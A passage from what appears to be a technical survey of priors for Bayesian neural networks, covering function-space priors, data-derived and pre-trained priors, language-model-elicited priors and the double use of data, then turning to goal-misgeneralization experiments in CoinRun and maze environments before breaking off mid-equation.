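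Another option is to tune the activation function, which helps determine a wide network's kernel. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) fitted weight variances and a flexible activation together to match a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, whose functions are rougher than those of a squared-exponential kernel. Learning the activation alone was generally not enough, but learning both gave a much better match. A network with one wide hidden layer then matched or outperformed the deeper networks of Tran and colleagues. Its simple Gaussian weight prior should also be easier to sample from than a normalizing flow.

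### Calculating a weight prior from the kernel

Matsubara, Oates and Briol avoid the search by calculating the covariance of the weights from the target kernel, which gives their *ridgelet prior*. The calculation relies on a network's output approximating an integral over functions that each vary in a single direction, as a hidden unit's output does. They prove that the network's prior approaches the target as this approximation improves.

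The calculation requires a lot of computation for large networks and for inputs with many features. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (Alberts and Bilionis, 2026) reports that the amount of computation grows with the cube of the layer width, and that the error bound contains a term proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. Here $D$ is the number of points used to approximate the integral and $d$ is the number of input features. Halving that term takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a thousand times as many for ten features.

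Alberts and Bilionis instead break the kernel into a series of patterns $\phi_n$, such as waves of increasing frequency, each with a prior variance $\lambda_n$. They then give weights $w$ the density

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_n\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(\int f_w(x)\,\phi_n(x)\,dx\Big)^2\right),$$

where $f_w$ is the network's function. The integral measures how much of each pattern the function contains. One unit of a pattern with variance $1$ adds $0.5$ to the penalty, while one unit of a pattern with variance $0.01$ adds $50$.

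The result only approximates the Gaussian process, partly because the formula assigns density to weights, so a function that many weight settings produce gets more probability than its penalty alone would give it. The quality of the approximation also depends on the number of patterns. For Brownian motion, a very jagged random path, 20 patterns account for 99% of the variance, but networks drawn with 20 missed the fine detail. Alberts and Bilionis needed about 1,000 for a close statistical match.

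They also applied the method to atmospheric carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, using four years of data to predict up to two years ahead. Their prior contained a rising trend and a yearly cycle. The predictions kept the yearly cycle and became less certain with time. However, the comparison network, which had an ordinary Gaussian prior, also lacked the first network's layer of sine and cosine features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the architecture.

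### Comparing functions during inference

The second approach leaves the weight prior alone and changes the objective. Instead of a distribution over weights, variational inference then looks for a distribution $q$ over functions that maximises

$$E_q[\log p(D\mid f)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the chosen Gaussian process.

Sun and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, along with the proof mentioned earlier that the divergence is a maximum over finite sets of inputs. Since nobody can search every finite set, they average the divergence over random sets drawn partly from the training inputs and partly from the surrounding region. This average can't exceed the maximum, so the penalty is too weak.

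Burt and colleagues tested the effect of this shortcut in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. With 20 features and 40 observations, the approximate versions tended to fit the noise in the data. On some real datasets, Sun and colleagues' estimator for the gradient of the divergence moved the result further from the true posterior.

### Why the divergence can be infinite

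Burt and colleagues also proved that the full divergence is infinite for nearly all the networks and Gaussian processes people would want to compare. It is infinite whenever $q$ gives positive probability to a set of functions that has zero probability under $p$. A network with a fixed number of weights can produce only a small subset of all possible functions, and a typical Gaussian process gives that subset zero probability.

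The problem already arises with two inputs in the model $f(x)=wx$. Its values at $x=1$ and $x=2$ are $w$ and $2w$, so the pair lies on a fixed line in the plane. Suppose the target prior makes the two values independent, each with mean $0$ and variance $1$. This prior gives the line probability zero, so the divergence is infinite for every distribution of $w$.

The Wasserstein distance doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how far the values have to move. In this example, the version that averages squared distances is smallest when $w$ has mean $0$ and variance $0.2$, where it equals $1$.

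In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) keep the KL divergence finite by using the same architecture for the prior and the approximate posterior. The divergence between functions then can't exceed the divergence between weights, because the weights determine the function. The drawback is that the prior must come from a distribution over the architecture's weights, so it can contain only functions that the architecture can produce. Even a difference in width between the two networks can make the divergence infinite, as Burt and colleagues proved it does for single-hidden-layer ReLU networks.

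*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) allows a Gaussian process prior by changing the divergence. It approximates the network as linear in its weights, which makes the network's distribution over functions Gaussian, and uses a regularised divergence that in effect adds a little independent noise to both distributions before comparing them. In the example above, if $w$ has variance $1$, adding noise of variance $0.01$ gives a divergence of $3.0$, variance $0.0001$ gives $5.3$, and variance $0.000001$ gives $7.6$.

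The divergence still grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but the growing term is the same for every Gaussian distribution of $w$, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The regularised divergence is smallest when $w$ has mean $0$ and variance $0.2$, as with the Wasserstein distance. The function values then have variances of $0.2$ and $0.8$ and are perfectly correlated, whereas the target has two variances of $1$ and no correlation. Neither method can produce functions that the architecture can't represent.

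### Penalising one function at a time

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid comparing distributions altogether. They train a single network with a penalty on its function, then add uncertainty around the trained solution. At each training step, they draw a fresh set of measurement points $C$, which they call context points, and add

$$\frac12\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big)^{\top}K(C,C)^{-1}\big(f(C)-\mu(C)\big)$$

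to the usual loss. Here $\mu$ is the prior mean and $K$ the kernel. This is how improbable the network's values are under the Gaussian process, apart from a constant.

Suppose the prior has mean zero and variance one, and two context points are close enough for their values to have a correlation of $0.9$. If the network outputs $1$ at both points, the penalty is $0.53$. If it outputs $1$ at the first and $-1$ at the second, the penalty is $10$, because the prior makes this pair of values about 13,000 times less probable than the matching pair.

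Cinquin and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained solution. A penalty on functions alone often fails to give a valid distribution over weights, because the weights can move indefinitely in some directions without changing the function. They therefore approximate the network as linear near the solution and leave out directions that don't affect the function. The resulting uncertainty covers only functions that the trained network can reach by small changes to its weights, so the architecture and training data still limit which functions are included.

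They tested the method on two problems where scientists know a good deal about the function. In one, they forecast carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, with a kernel designed for that record. In the other, they used measurements from drifting buoys to estimate ocean currents elsewhere in the Gulf of Mexico, with a kernel that reflects the physics of flow. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Method | Carbon dioxide | Ocean currents |
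|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation with a weight prior | 28.26 | 0.0320 |
| function-space variational inference (Sun and colleagues) | 38.38 | 0.0184 |
| Gaussian process | 35.66 | 0.0131 |
| FSP-Laplace | 8.90 | 0.0169 |

On the carbon dioxide data, all three networks received the same periodic features, so the gap between FSP-Laplace and the ordinary Laplace approximation is good evidence that the function prior helped. But a suitable prior was not enough by itself, since the Gaussian process had the same prior as FSP-Laplace and four times its error, and the method of Sun and colleagues did worse than the network with a weight prior. All three networks also gave the observations a lower probability than the Gaussian process did, because they underestimated the noise.

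On ocean currents, every method with a function prior had a much lower error than the one with a weight prior. The Gaussian process was more accurate than any of the networks, although FSP-Laplace gave better probabilities.

The choice of kernel matters most where there are no data. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, applied FSP-Laplace to noisy samples of a sine wave with a periodic kernel and with a Matérn kernel. A Gaussian process with a periodic kernel predicts that the wave continues forever, while the predictions of one with a Matérn kernel return to the prior mean. As in the earlier periodic example, the periodic kernel is better only if the wave does continue.

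### Away from the measurement points

All these methods enforce the prior only over a chosen set or region of inputs, and a perfect match there guarantees little elsewhere. Consider a network with two weights,

$$f(x)=w_1x+w_2\max(0,x-1),$$

and a target prior under which the values at $x=1$ and $x=2$ are independent with variance $1$. Drawing $a$ and $b$ from independent standard Gaussians and setting $w_1=a$ and $w_2=b-2a$ matches the target exactly at both points. If the target also has variance $1$ at every other input, the comparison looks like this:

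| Input | Target variance | Network variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (measurement point) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (measurement point) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 145 |

Beyond $x=1$ the function is a straight line, so the network extends whatever slope it has between the two measurement points. The target prior does not affect that behaviour. A learned activation made of straight pieces has the same limitation, because it is also straight beyond its last bend.

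The earlier argument about DirClip also applies to methods that add a penalty to a weight prior. A penalty that depends only on the function's values at the measurement points doesn't change the prior for its other values conditional on those. It can therefore alter predictions elsewhere only through correlations that the weight prior and architecture already created. Drawing new points at every training step covers a region more thoroughly, but the same limit applies outside that region. Cinquin and colleagues describe their periodic functions as periodic within the range of the context points. In their carbon dioxide example, Alberts and Bilionis defined the prior on an interval that included the two years they wanted to predict.

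D'Angelo and Henning point out that choosing this region in advance is difficult in practice, and compare it to training on unfamiliar inputs. Measurement points are much easier to collect than training data because they need no labels, but someone still has to know which inputs to include. For the delivery robot, the measurement points would have to include buildings where the parcel desk and the green sign are apart, and the prior would have to specify what the robot should do there.

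Results on images show how much the choice of context points matters. Cinquin and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. They drew the context points either uniformly at random or from KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. The table shows how accurately a single threshold on the network's uncertainty separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

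| Method | Trained on MNIST | Trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Laplace approximation with a weight prior | 90.7% | 80.1% |
| FSP-Laplace, random context points | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| FSP-Laplace, KMNIST context points | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The function prior made no clear difference when the penalty was applied at random points. Random pixel values look like static, so the penalty acted mostly on images unlike anything in the test. Using images of real characters instead raised the scores sharply without changing accuracy on ordinary test images. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to find good function priors for inputs with so many dimensions.

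### Choosing the points for ships in a harbour

In *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, Lee, Koo and Kim (2026) compared two ways of choosing measurement points, using a week of position reports from ships around New York and New Jersey. Their network takes a ship's position, speed and course and returns how quickly each is changing, and a numerical solver adds up those changes to give a path. For every test trajectory, they fitted a new network to 10 to 20 minutes of reports and predicted the next 10 minutes. Each fit typically had only five to ten observations, so the prior had a large influence.

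They kept the usual Gaussian weight prior and added a penalty that favours smooth changes, enforced at fixed sets of points. One set came from a clustering algorithm that picked typical states from the training trajectories. The other concentrated on states near turns and slowdowns, where they expected a smoothness assumption to be most informative.

| Prior | Average error | Error after 10 minutes | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
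|---|---|---|---|
| weight prior only | 3.03 km | 4.47 km | 18.90 |
| function prior, typical states | 2.80 km | 3.97 km | 19.31 |
| function prior, near manoeuvres | 2.66 km | 3.82 km | 18.96 |

Points near manoeuvres gave the lowest position errors, on average 12% below those of the weight prior. The evidence is weak because there were only 40 test trajectories, and the standard deviation of the errors across them was 1.7 to 2.0 km. Neither function prior improved the log-likelihood, though the one with points near manoeuvres did slightly better on another measure of the quality of the probabilities. The errors were also large, given that a ship travelling at 10 knots covers only about 3.1 km in 10 minutes.

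The penalty also constrains the path only indirectly. As Lee, Koo and Kim note, two networks can satisfy the prior at the measurement points and still predict different paths, because the solver also uses the network's output at every state in between. For a ship in a state far from all the measurement points, such as one moving much faster than any in the training data, the prediction would depend mainly on the ship's own few reports, the architecture and the original Gaussian weight prior.

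## Priors built from data

A function-space prior is only as good as the knowledge of whoever writes it. Several groups have instead built the prior from data: unlabelled inputs, networks trained on other tasks, simulators, or the text used to train a language model.

### A prior from the training inputs

Izmailov and colleagues designed the EmpCov prior (short for "empirical covariance") to fix the failure that they had traced to linear dependences among the inputs. They shift the training inputs so that each feature averages zero, then compute the inputs' covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each first-layer unit's incoming weights get the prior

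$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The later layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior. For any direction $p$ of length 1 in the input space, the prior variance of the weights along $p$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p\cdot w)=\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(p\cdot x)+\epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p\cdot x)$ measures how much the training inputs vary along $p$. If they don't vary at all, only $\epsilon$ remains. The posterior still equals the prior in that direction, but the prior is now so narrow that the random weights do little harm. For a convolutional network, $\Sigma$ comes from the small patches of image that the filters see.

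In the earlier model with two features that always agree in training, independent weights with variance $1$ gave the prediction at $(1,-1)$ a mean of $0$ and a variance of $2$. EmpCov with $\epsilon=0.01$ keeps the mean at $0$ and cuts the variance to $0.02$. A cold posterior at $T=0.01$ would do the same, but it would also count every label a hundred times.

EmpCov does not remove the dependence on units. Recording the first feature in units that make its values three times as large moves the mean at the same input to $1.6$, as it did under the ordinary prior. The variance is only $0.036$, so the prediction has little uncertainty even though it depends on the choice of units.

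Izmailov and colleagues tested EmpCov with a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The prior improved accuracy on most kinds of shifted input and made the Bayesian average competitive with a deep ensemble. The gains were largest on noisy images and on images from a different source, such as house numbers for a network trained on handwritten digits. With a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

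### Where EmpCov still failed

The same network gained almost nothing on brightened or foggy digits and did slightly worse on digits with a stripe. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast, the Bayesian average remained less accurate than the MAP solution. Fog and brightness reduce accuracy through the sum of each filter's weights, so Izmailov and colleagues proposed a second prior that pulls this sum towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy on those two corruptions but not on Gaussian noise. This prior was designed using knowledge of which corruptions to expect, so it is closer to a hand-written prior than to one built from data.

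EmpCov assumes that a direction matters in proportion to how much the inputs vary along it. Izmailov and colleagues point out that this is wrong when people write digits on many different wallpapers, because most of the variation comes from the wallpaper and EmpCov restricts the weights that respond to the digit. The assumption also fails for rare signals, such as a warning light that comes on in one of 60,000 training examples. The light's variance is about $1/60{,}000$, so with $\alpha=1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, its weight gets a prior standard deviation of $0.004$, compared with $0.5$ for a light that is on half the time.

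The same assumption is a weakness on Shift-MNIST, where ten pixels reveal the label in training but are absent at test time. These pixels vary a great deal in training, so EmpCov gives them large weights. Covariance between inputs contains no information about which of two predictive features is the right one. Replacing an ordinary Gaussian prior with EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The convolutional network's accuracy stayed at about 64%, but both networks assigned lower probabilities to the correct labels.

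### A prior that changes with each new input

A prior can also use the input that the network is about to classify. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, replace $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights, $x_{1:N}$ the training inputs and $x^*$ the new input. They define it through an *energy function*, a score whose exponential gives the unnormalised density. For classification the score is

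$$E(\theta)=\sum_{y}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Big],$$

where $y$ runs over every possible label, whether or not it is the correct one.

With two labels, each input multiplies the density by $p(0\mid x,\theta)\,p(1\mid x,\theta)$. This factor is $0.25$ when the network gives each label a probability of $0.5$, $0.09$ when the probabilities are $0.9$ and $0.1$, and about $0.01$ when they are $0.99$ and $0.01$. The prior therefore favours networks with uncertain predictions, which is the opposite of what the DirClip prior does. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary examples for every input, one with each label. The real labels can outweigh the imaginary ones at the training inputs, but there are no real labels at $x^*$.

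Logistic regression is a linear model that passes its output through an S-shaped function to give a probability. If one feature is zero throughout training but not at $x^*$, the training inputs don't constrain that feature's weight, so its prior comes entirely from the term for $x^*$. The predicted probability at $x^*$ is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. This uncertainty is sensible if the feature matters. But the formula gives the same result however slightly the feature differs from zero, because the weight can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a corner pixel was always black in training, brightening it by 1% would be enough to make the average prediction one half.

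Slavutsky and Blei avoid sampling a new posterior for every input by training a second network, which takes the new input and a summary of the training set and returns a Gaussian over the final layer's weights. Ordinary training fixes the weights in the earlier layers, so it would still determine the weights that multiply MNIST's corner pixels.

The second network must be trained on shifted inputs, which are usually unavailable. Slavutsky and Blei therefore draw many small samples, called *synthetic environments*, from the training set. By chance, some have an unusual mix of inputs. The training objective sums performance over all environments and penalises differences between them. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one will resemble the test distribution, provided every kind of test input occurs in the training set. The number of samples their proof requires grows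 exponentially with the number of kinds of input.

In all six image experiments, the method was more accurate than three others that raise uncertainty as inputs move away from the training data. The experiments covered three corruptions of CIFAR-10 and three shifts in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. But the training data contained information about these shifts, because 10% of each training set came from the type of image that made up 90% of the test set. The synthetic environments probably contributed little here, because they were unlikely to resemble the test set. On CelebA, training used ten environments of 20 images at each of 50 steps. The chance that at least one of these 500 environments drew at least half its images from the rare type is about 0.4%.

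Two artificial experiments included regions without training data. In one, the training inputs lay between $0$ and $0.5$ and the test inputs between $0$ and $1$, with labels scattered around a straight line. The method's typical error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 for the next best method. In the other, the training data for a classifier had no inputs in the middle of the range. The method matched the best competitor's accuracy of 90% and had better calibrated probabilities, with more uncertainty in the gap. All the methods used the same small network, but the comparison left out an ordinary Bayesian network with a fixed prior, so it doesn't isolate the adaptive prior's contribution.

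### Priors from trained networks

Unlike unlabelled inputs, trained networks carry information about which functions are useful. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2021) examined the weights of conventionally trained networks and found that they did not follow independent Gaussians. The weights of fully connected networks had heavier tails, and neighbouring weights within a convolutional network's filters were correlated. Building each property into the prior for the same type of network improved the Bayesian network's classification accuracy. The heavy-tailed priors also reduced the cold posterior effect, which is the improvement in predictions from cooling the posterior, but the correlated priors slightly increased it.

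These priors copy only the general shape of the trained weights. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, transfer much more. Their method has three steps:

1. Start from a network trained on a large source dataset, here a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. Train it a little longer, record how the weights move, and fit a Gaussian to them with SWAG.
2. Multiply the Gaussian's covariance by a number $\lambda$, chosen for accuracy on held-out data from the new task.
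3. Use the result as the prior for the new task, and then either sample the posterior or find its peak.

The second step is necessary because the two tasks differ. With more source photographs, the Gaussian narrows around weights that suit ImageNet, but the weights that suit flowers or street scenes may still be uncertain. Setting $\lambda$ too low hurt accuracy much more than setting it too high.

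Ordinary fine-tuning uses pre-trained weights only as a starting point. The pre-trained prior influences the weights throughout training, and its covariance determines how strongly it penalizes changes in each direction. Training with this prior was consistently more accurate than fine-tuning on four image classification tasks, with the largest advantage at intermediate amounts of data. Replacing the covariance with one that treats all directions alike lowered accuracy, so the differences between directions were useful. On Cityscapes, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, the overlap with the correct labels rose from 73.2% with fine-tuning to 76.5% with a prior from a network pre-trained without labels. An ordinary zero-centred prior reached 75.5%, so most of that gain did not need the pre-trained prior.

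Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, which contains 2,000 newer photographs of the same ten classes. The pre-trained prior again gave the best accuracy, but this was a mild test of shifted inputs, since the newer photographs differ from the originals much less than corrupted images do.

The layer that produces the new task's labels has no pre-trained counterpart, so it keeps an independent zero-centred Gaussian prior. Suppose a unit in the pre-trained part responds to feathers, and the new training set contains no feathers. The unit outputs zero on every training image, so the posterior for its outgoing weights is the same hand-chosen Gaussian as the prior. A photograph of a bird would activate the unit, and its output would be multiplied by random weights drawn from that prior, just as a bright corner pixel is.

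### Simulators and synthetic tasks

An engineer with a simulator can generate functions instead of finding trained networks. In *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) draw a function from the prior by giving a simulator random settings, such as the mass and length of a pendulum, and adding a draw from a Gaussian process, which represents whatever the simulator omits, such as friction. They use these functions as a function-space prior for a Bayesian neural network.

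They first trained on two observations of a wave, using a simulator prior made of waves of various heights and frequencies. Away from the two points, this prior gave an accurate mean and narrow uncertainty, while a Gaussian process prior on its own gave an inaccurate mean and wide uncertainty. The narrow uncertainty was justified because the true function was of the same type as the simulated ones.

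A harder test used a radio-controlled car that had to park in reverse at speed, with a simple model of steering as the simulator. The car needed about half as many attempts with this prior as without it. The manoeuvre involves drifting, but the simulator omits the tyres' sideways slip, so the network still had to learn part of the physics from the car. On a simulated pendulum, removing the Gaussian process made predictions worse once data were plentiful, because no setting of the simulator could reproduce the forces it omitted.

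Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero, so the prediction approaches the simulator's. The prediction's uncertainty there depends on a variance and a length scale that the researchers choose by hand. If the car has never been driven on ice and the simulator doesn't include ice, neither the data nor the simulator contains information about how the car skids on it.

A network can also be trained on synthetic functions to act as the prior. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to reproduce random draws from a Gaussian process, one for each value of a random input $z$. They then froze this network and added its output to that of a second network, which learned from real measurements. In a search for molecules that block EGFR, a protein involved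 in some cancers, the combination matched the best result of a greedy search in five times fewer rounds. This test favoured the method, however, because about 33,000 of the 46,000 candidates had artificial labels drawn from a Gaussian process much like the one used to train the prior. In a second search, through a library of real measurements, the method needed up to ten times fewer rounds.

*Prior-fitted networks* go further and replace the whole calculation with a trained network. The training data are many synthetic tasks, each consisting of a small dataset $D$ and one more input $x^*$ with its label $y^*$, all generated from a function drawn at random from the prior. The network takes $D$ and $x^*$ as input, and training maximises the average log-probability it assigns to $y^*$. The prediction that maximises this average is the posterior predictive $p(y^*\mid x^*,D)$ under that prior.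 A perfectly trained network would therefore perform Bayesian inference without representing a posterior.

The generator of the synthetic tasks is the prior. Suppose the label copies the first feature in 80% of the tasks and the second feature in the other 20%. The network is then given a real dataset in which the two features always agree. When they disagree at a new input, the best prediction under the training objective assigns 80% probability to the first feature's value, a number set by whoever wrote the generator.

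### Language models as a source of priors

Language models are trained on text about many more subjects than any one statistician has studied, so several groups have asked them for priors. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes a problem and a statistical model in a prompt, then asks for several sets of prior settings, with reasons and confidence scores. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested such priors on linear and logistic regressions with four to ten features. These regressions are far simpler than neural networks, but each suggested coefficient can be compared with an estimate from the full dataset.

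To rule out memorised data, one test used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had finished training. With 20 sales to learn from, a prior centred on the model's suggestions reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best zero-centred prior. The advantage was gone by 100 sales. On 18 further problems, chosen by a fixed rule, the suggestions clearly reduced the error on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on four, by 8.8% to 57%.

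An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors of different answers had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, even across rewordings of the question and models from different companies. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude Opus 4.7 had no names to connect the problem to its training text. It returned the usual statistical default, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, for every coefficient every time.

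Much of the shared error arose because the language models' answers tended to describe how the label changes with each feature on its own, rather than with the other features held fixed. The two differ when features vary together. In the two-feature model, the label rises by $2$ for each unit of either feature on its own, so the suggested means would be $2$ and $2$. Training fixes $w_1+w_2$ at $2$, so equal means with equal variances give $w_1=w_2=1$ on average. The prediction at $(1,-1)$ is then $0$, as it was with no suggestion.

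### Using the data twice

The usual objection to all these methods is that a prior should describe beliefs held before seeing the data. If the same data shape the prior and then enter the likelihood, they are counted twice. In the one-weight model introduced at the start, a single observation of $2$ at $x=1$ moved the mean to $1.6$ and the variance to $0.2$. Using that posterior as the prior and adding the same observation gives a mean of $1.78$ and a variance of $0.11$, so the model becomes more certain without any new information.

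EmpCov avoids this because it ignores the labels. Regression and classification treat the inputs as given, so a prior may depend on them, and Bayes' rule becomes

$$p(w\mid X,y)\propto p(y\mid X,w)\,p(w\mid X),$$

in which each label enters once. The same reply covers the prior of Slavutsky and Blei, with a complication. Their prior depends on the new input, so two questions put to the same network rest on two different priors, and there need not be one distribution over functions that gives both answers. EmpCov has a weaker form of the problem, since collecting more inputs changes the prior even if nobody labels them.

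Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reply that any informative prior comes from earlier data, and that learning one is legitimate as long as the labelled data used to learn it are not also used in the new task's likelihood. If both datasets came from the same source, using the posterior from the first as the prior for the second would give exactly the posterior for all the data together. Their own procedure departs slightly from this rule, because they choose $\lambda$ for its accuracy on held-out labels and then return those labels to the training set. The effect is probably small, since a single number can hold only a little information from thousands of labels.

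Fitting the prior's scale to the training labels is a clearer case of double use, which can improve the central prediction and still leave the model overconfident. Using 20 observations, Zou and Liu compared a zero-centred prior of variance 1 with one whose variance maximises the marginal likelihood. The fitted prior predicted better on three of four benchmarks. But its intervals that should have contained 90% of the coefficients contained only 59% to 83%, compared with at least 89% for the fixed prior.

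Counting the labels twice has no direct effect on an independent silent weight, but fitting the prior's scale does. Suppose a corner weight shares its prior variance with one weight that the data fix at $0.1$. The variance that makes $0.1$ most probable is $0.01$, so the corner weight gets a standard deviation of $0.1$, even though no observation informs it. A prior over the variance would keep more uncertainty, since many larger variances could also have produced a weight of $0.1$.

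### When the other dataset is silent too

Even a prior that meets every criterion for legitimacy can transfer only the information in its source data. In the two-feature model, for example, both weights start with mean 0 and variance 1. Updating them on a source dataset of ten observations with noise variance 1 gives the prior for the new task, whose data fix $w_1+w_2=2$.

| Source dataset | Prediction at $(1,-1)$ after the new task |
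|---|---|
| none | mean 0, variance 2 |
| ten observations at $(1,1)$, averaging 2 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| ten observations at $(1,0)$, averaging 2 | mean 1.67, variance 0.33 |
| ten observations at $(1,0)$, averaging 0 | mean −1.67, variance 0.33 |

Source data in which the two features differ largely determine which feature the network's predictions follow where the training data are silent, and they can favor either one. If the features always agree in the source data, even a million observations provide no information about which one to follow.

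That result assumes an exact posterior for the source task. The SWAG approximation used to build the pre-trained priors can do worse, because it assigns very little variance to combinations of weights that weight decay has shrunk. In the second row of the table, its prior would put both weights near 1 with almost no uncertainty about their difference. The model for the new task would then confidently predict $0$ at $(1,-1)$, which neither dataset supports.

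An engineer might build the delivery robot's prior from data on a thousand other buildings. If the parcel desk and the green sign are in different places in fifty of them, and the robot learned to go to the desk there, the prior will favour the desk in the new building. But if the sign hangs above the desk in all thousand, the odds between the two goals will be the same as before the robot saw any building.

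## Experiments in which several goals or cues fit the training data

Researchers have trained many systems on data in which two goals, or several cues, always lead to the same correct answer. They then test each system on cases where the goals or cues lead to different answers, to find out which one it learned.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. Agents therefore earned the same reward in training whether they aimed for the coin or for the right-hand end.

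When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent running to the end sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often it would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin less often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

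Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Agents in a maze task needed more variety, and kept using the cheese's original location in the upper right corner as a guide until training spread the cheese over a fairly large region.

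The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Their training levels fit at least three goals (reaching the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right), and the two parts learned different ones from the same levels. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

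*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information and then pursued the coin correctly. If the likelihood treats the inputs as given, levels without rewards contain no evidence about which goal is right. The improvement must therefore come from the learning algorithm's assumptions about what to do when possible goals require different actions.

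### How many separating levels are enough?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The share ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and they also trained agents on no such levels and on only such levels. The three environments were mazes in which a mouse looks for objects. The last column gives the approximate share at which standard training began to produce the intended behaviour.

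| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour in only 0.1% of the mix. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then has an average return at most 0.001 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent with either goal.

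The alternative is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between the return an agent gets in a level and the best possible return in that level. An adversary selects levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent runs to an empty corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary selects more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return for any mix of the available levels.

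Real adversaries are imperfect. The experiments tested two: one stores high-regret levels and replays them, and the other also makes random edits to them. Both need the best possible return in each level, which was either estimated from the best score so far in that level or computed exactly by a program that solves the maze. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of adversary and method produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The editing adversary with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of such levels tested. With estimated regret, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests, because an agent rarely gets a high score by chance in levels with few chests and the estimates of the best return there were too low.

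This method leaves the prior unchanged and adds training data that separate the goals. When the original mix contained no levels that separate them, replay could not find any, and the editing adversary could succeed only if its edits could create such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels. For the delivery robot, the engineers would need a simulator that can move the green sign away from the desk, and a reward for reaching the desk when the sign is elsewhere.

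### A posterior over policies

The closest thing to a Bayesian version of these experiments uses a simplified Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls. Rewards do not define a likelihood, so Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace it with a penalty on regret. With weights $w$, prior $\phi(w)$ and $n$ recorded episodes, their generalised posterior is

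$$p(w\mid D_n)\propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\phi(w),$$

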